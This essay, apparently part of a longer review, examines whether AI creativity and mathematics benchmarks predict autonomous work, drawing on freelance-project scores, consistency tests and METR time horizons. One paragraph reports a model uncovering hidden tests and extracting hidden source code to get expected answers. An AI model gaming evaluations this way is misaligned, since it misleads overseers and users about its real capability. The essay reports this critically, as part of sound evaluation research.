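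In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each one of the ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a short paper about it, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

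This is probably because a proposal can sound original when it ignores the difficulty that deterred others. Reviewers of a finished paper can see that the method barely beat a simple alternative, or that the experiment left out an obvious comparison. The model in this study dates from 2024, so we can infer little from the result about what current models can do. But it does show that ratings of unexecuted ideas are poor evidence, whether the ideas came from people or models.

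Newer work runs the proposed experiments automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang, Choi and colleagues had models propose changes to how a language model is trained, ran each proposal and fed the results back. Within ten rounds, the search cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. When they instead trained the model that proposed the ideas, rewarding it for good results, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple, safe changes. Rewarding success can therefore narrow the range of ideas a system proposes, even when a computer can score the results.

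In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years reaching the same explanation, which was still unpublished. It later emerged that one of their earlier papers contained an important part of the answer. The system deserves some credit for combining known findings, but that is not the same as starting from nothing, and a proof checker could not have detected the difference.

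### Does massive search count as creativity?

Some of these results came out of enormous amounts of trial and error. Anthropic describes an early attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a celebrated conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to take "a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands between them, and it came back with a partial result. (A proof of the hypothesis itself followed in November 2026, also with AI.)

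A critic can say that any system will solve something if it tries often enough, and that the public hears only about the successes. modetsolutions, in *Weaponized Miscommunication*, makes this complaint about the claim that a model had "autonomously solved" an open problem. People had picked the batch of problems, the model had solved this one in only some of its attempts, and readers had to work that out from a chart in the announcement. The complaint is fair about the publicity. The 372 solved problems in OpenAI's October release also came from a much longer list. Fortnow notes that the AI solved under 10 percent of the problems it received, so there must have been more than 3,700.

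But selecting only the successes is less misleading here than it was with GPT-2's poems, where people judged which ones were good. When Lean picks the one correct proof out of a hundred attempts, the selection doesn't depend on human taste. Frequent failure is also compatible with great ability, since a mathematician who solved one in ten of the famous open problems she tried would be among the greatest alive. The failure rate matters more for judging reliability, meaning whether the model will solve the next problem.

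It is also easy to overrate how much generating more text helps a model find a proof. A program typing at random on a 30-key keyboard could produce about 10⁷⁴ different lines of 50 characters, and a proof is much longer than a line. A model that finds a proof within 14 million tokens must have skipped almost every possibility without examining it, and Boden thought that picking out the valuable combinations was the hard part of creativity.

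Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that a mathematician compared another of the year's results to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Deep Blue won by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess, whereas the general-purpose models that now do mathematics can also write stories and play unfamiliar games. Large-scale search seems compatible with creativity, as it is in evolution. How much intelligence a search shows depends on how well it is guided, and the number of attempts is as informative about that as the final proof.

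### Solving problems and posing them

Bringsjord does not count problem-solving as origination, however hard the problem, so none of this would impress him. Many scientists hold a milder version of this view. Hassabis, for example, often points out that AlphaGo found a brilliant move in Go, but nobody has built a system that could invent a game as good as Go.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) illustrates the difference between posing a good question and giving a correct answer. Impagliazzo and Paturi's conjecture turned out to be false, so it would have scored zero on any test that marks answers right or wrong. Yet it shaped a large part of their field for 27 years. A good question can be worth more than the correct answer to a dull one, and a proof checker cannot measure that value.

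The papers that followed the refutation show how people and models now divide the work. Majdoddin chose the research questions and directions, and used Claude models to search the literature, develop the proofs and draft the text. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches, but say the main ideas were theirs. If this is typical, people still pose the problems, but perhaps from habit or because they enjoy it, so this isn't evidence that models would be bad at it.

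The line between solving problems and posing them is not very sharp. To solve a hard problem, a mathematician usually has to replace it with a better one. Anthropic's model did this when it turned a puzzle about switches into a sum over tables. Majdoddin found the new problem interesting enough to study apart from 3-SAT, and his paper ends with a section of open questions. If other mathematicians take them up, the model will have helped pose a good problem without being asked to.

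Testing directly whether a model can ask good research questions would be slow. Blind reviewers could rate its questions, but Si and colleagues have shown that ratings made before anyone does the research are unreliable. Examiners could also borrow Hassabis's method, give a model the mathematics of 1998, and see whether it proposes anything like the exponential time hypothesis. That test would reward the model for asking what people asked, and would give no credit for a better question they overlooked. It would be more convincing if mathematicians chose to spend years of their own time on a question that a machine had raised.

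## Whether high scores predict autonomous work

An employer deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised will want to know whether its success on open problems predicts how well it will do the job. Bringsjord and Sen argued that a machine able to improvise has a minimal kind of autonomy, but this doesn't show how often it will finish its work. Finding that out requires comparing test scores with results on real tasks that models carry out without human guidance.

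### What evidence of transfer would look like

A creativity test is useful for predicting autonomous work only if it improves on predictions made from a model's general capability. A high correlation between many models' creativity scores and their scores on a set of real jobs would not be enough to show this, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Their arithmetic, translation and programming have all improved together, so almost any test will seem to predict performance on almost any other.

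Statisticians can check this with a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two scores after removing what each shares with a third. Write r(c,w) for the correlation between creativity and work, and use g for general capability:

partial correlation = [r(c,w) − r(c,g) · r(w,g)] / √[(1 − r(c,g)²) · (1 − r(w,g)²)]

Suppose creativity scores correlate with success at work at 0.80, and both correlate with general capability at 0.90. The partial correlation between creativity scores and success, controlling for general capability, is then (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, so the creativity test adds almost nothing to a measure of general capability. If creativity scores correlated with success at 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.47 and the test would be worth giving.

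Factor analysis extends this idea to many tests at once. Researchers use it to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain why the scores rise and fall together. Creativity scores would give employers new information if creativity tests and real work shared a factor that tests of mathematics and coding lacked. If a single general factor explained all the scores, the creativity tests would mostly show which models were newest.

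The studies of creativity tests described so far do not show whether high scores predict autonomous work. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared scores on the Divergent Association Task only with other short writing tasks. Bhushan and colleagues studied machine-learning competitions, which were closer to real work, but the agents' more novel entries did not tend to win better medals, which weakens the case for using novelty as a predictor. The other evidence is indirect and comes from how models that excel at unfamiliar problems perform on realistic work.

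### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures something close to autonomy. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects for it, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include animations, floor plans, browser games and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

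An agent receives the original brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard.

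The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost all the work failed in the first round. Two people who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, so it would be useful to measure it again now that many more results are good enough for evaluators to disagree about.

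In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Across the agents tested, evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the results, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent. One failed submission was an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes, and another showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

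The few successes were mostly creative projects, such as sound effects for a retro video game, advertisements and logos. This suggests that the agents failed most of the other projects for reasons other than a lack of creative ability. For example, an agent that could design an attractive logo might still have sent the client a file that would not open.

Progress since then has been fast. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the record rose from 2.5 percent to 4.17 percent and then to 15.8 percent, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of that rise came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. In a set of 240 projects, 2.5 percent is six projects and 41.3 percent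 is about 99.

### A wide gap within one model

GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent on the RLI in the same comparison, which means that its work was unacceptable on about four freelance projects out of five. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that most mathematicians could not solve. Its mathematics score was therefore a poor guide to whether it could do freelance work unsupervised.

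The cause of the gap is much harder to identify. A FrontierMath problem is given as text, and software can check the answer. An RLI project can involve hours of work with several programs, and the agent has to see or hear whether the result is any good. A person then judges the result by professional standards. The gap could come from the length of the work, the tools, the perception or the judging, and researchers cannot separate these by comparing the two total scores. They could separate them by changing one at a time, for example by giving the agent a written description of everything in its pictures.

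The percentages also measure different things. The RLI compares the agent with a different specialist on each project. Few people could produce an animation, a floor plan and a browser game that a client would pay for, so an intelligent person who attempted all 240 projects would probably fail most of them too. GPT-6 Astra's score of 21 percent therefore doesn't mean that it is a fifth as capable as a human worker.

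Timing may also matter. The best scores on both tests were near zero in 2025, and the mathematics scores then rose faster. Nobody can tell from scores on a single date whether real projects require something that current training does not provide or whether scores on them will just take longer to improve.

### Getting it right every time

Tests of creativity usually reward a system's best work, but a system working autonomously needs to be reliable because nobody is there to discard its failures.

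*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability with 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

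The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86 percent when they had to answer the same question correctly on all sixteen tries, because small error rates add up quickly over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen had to be correct.

If the leading models' errors had been spread randomly across questions, a success rate of 97 percent per answer would have produced a consistency score of about 60 percent. They scored higher because some of their errors recurred on the same questions. Across all the models, questions that a model always got wrong accounted for roughly half of the shortfall, and questions that it sometimes got wrong accounted for the rest. Occasional errors are harder for an employer to plan around than consistent ones.

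The exam probably understates how well the models do on ordinary easy questions, because its authors kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested their consistency.

About 73 percent of wrong answers involved misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. A test that asks for a proof or a short story can miss this weakness entirely, but it will soon cause errors in an agent that draws floor plans.

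Consistency on easy questions does not predict RLI results very well either, at least for the few models with published scores on both:

| Model | FrontierMath, hardest tier | Humanity's First Exam, consistency | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | – | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 49.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 83.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 63.0% | 21.3% |
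| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7% | 41.3% |

The Claude models rank in the same order on consistency as on the RLI, but GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than Fable 5.2 and completed only half as many RLI projects. GPT-6 Astra ranks above the two older Fable models on both FrontierMath and the RLI, as one would expect if newer models are better at everything. Whether ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, matches the RLI depends on which GPT-6 Astra score is used. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra under the standard harness, as it does on the RLI, but GPT-6 Astra's score with the provider adapter is higher than Fable 5.2's. There are too few models for any of these patterns to be statistically significant.

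### Catching mistakes and keeping to a goal

Suppose a project takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the agent never corrects its mistakes, it will succeed at about 37 percent of such projects. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, it will succeed at about 90 percent. An agent can therefore gain more from checking its work than from being slightly better at each step.

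Mazeika and colleagues traced many early RLI failures to agents that could not check and fix their results. The problem was worst in architecture, games and web development, where the agent has to look at the result or try it out. Playing the eight-second video before sending it, for example, would have revealed that something was wrong. Kelly and colleagues saw a simpler version of the same fault in small models, which sometimes worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one.

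Creativity tests rarely measure whether a system can tell its good attempts from its bad ones, because a proof checker or a person often rejects the bad ones. Someone who works independently, such as a freelancer, needs this ability, because clients would rarely rehire a person who sent them a hundred versions with only one good one.

An agent on a long job also has to keep track of the original request. OpenAI describes earlier models that lost track of it because they treated a later message from the user as a new goal. A model also has limited room for its working history and has to summarise it when the room runs out. If the summary leaves out why a repair failed, the model may try the same repair again. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work instead. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can pursue loosely defined engineering work for days, builds in checks, and says when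 it cannot reproduce a result. Habits like these may help explain its lead on the RLI, although nobody has measured how much they contribute.

Even the RLI leaves out much of what an autonomous worker would do. Its designers excluded projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the work succeeded, as a shop must after running a promotion. Running a business involves all three, so an agent with a perfect score might still be a poor choice to manage a shop for a year.

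### Measuring tasks in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how demanding a task an agent can complete. Its unit is the time a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it is likely to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model many tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks:

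chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

If h is 12 hours and b is 0.6, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 82 percent chance of completing a one-hour task. A user who wanted an 80 percent chance of success would have to limit it to tasks of about 1.2 hours or less. A model with a long horizon can therefore still be quite unreliable on much shorter tasks.

The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents often finish tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, so a task that took them 12 hours might take an experienced employee much less time. Most of the tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged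 the whole product instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Horizons have still grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026, when the record was about five hours, that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast was much too low. But the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few very long tasks to measure the horizon precisely.

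Cheating can change the estimate of a model's time horizon even more than a shortage of long tasks can. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Such cheating is resourceful, and might count as a success on a MacGyver problem. But a client who wanted working software would not accept a program that only passed the tests, so these attempts aren't evidence of autonomy.

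The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal proportional increases in the horizon represent equal progress. For AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

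METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

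### Will the gap close?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with easily verified results and their performance on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

The way models are trained is a plausible explanation for such a gap. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards success and is easiest when a computer can check for it immediately, as it can with a proof or a program that has tests. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. If skills learned from quick rewards do not carry over to such choices, models could keep getting better at mathematics while remaining poor at choosing what to work on.

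Other researchers and commentators expect AI to overcome this soon, partly because it is speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws on a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement. Outsiders cannot easily check the study's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

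The rise in RLI scores is stronger evidence against Kapoor and colleagues than faster AI research is. The best agent's score has risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, even though the test includes work such as logo design, and no computer can verify that a logo is good enough to sell. Faster AI research doesn't by itself refute Kapoor and colleagues, who also expect capabilities to improve quickly. Much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which they agree models do well.

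The RLI and the rejected papers may also differ in how much the agent had to decide. A freelance project is hard to mark automatically, but the client has already decided what to make and supplied the files. The agents that wrote the papers and the models that designed tests for METR had to make many more of the decisions about what was worth doing. Models seem to be improving rapidly at work that only people can judge, provided somebody else has specified it. There is much less sign of progress when the agent has to choose the goal. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, it will be hard to argue that the chasm is still growing.
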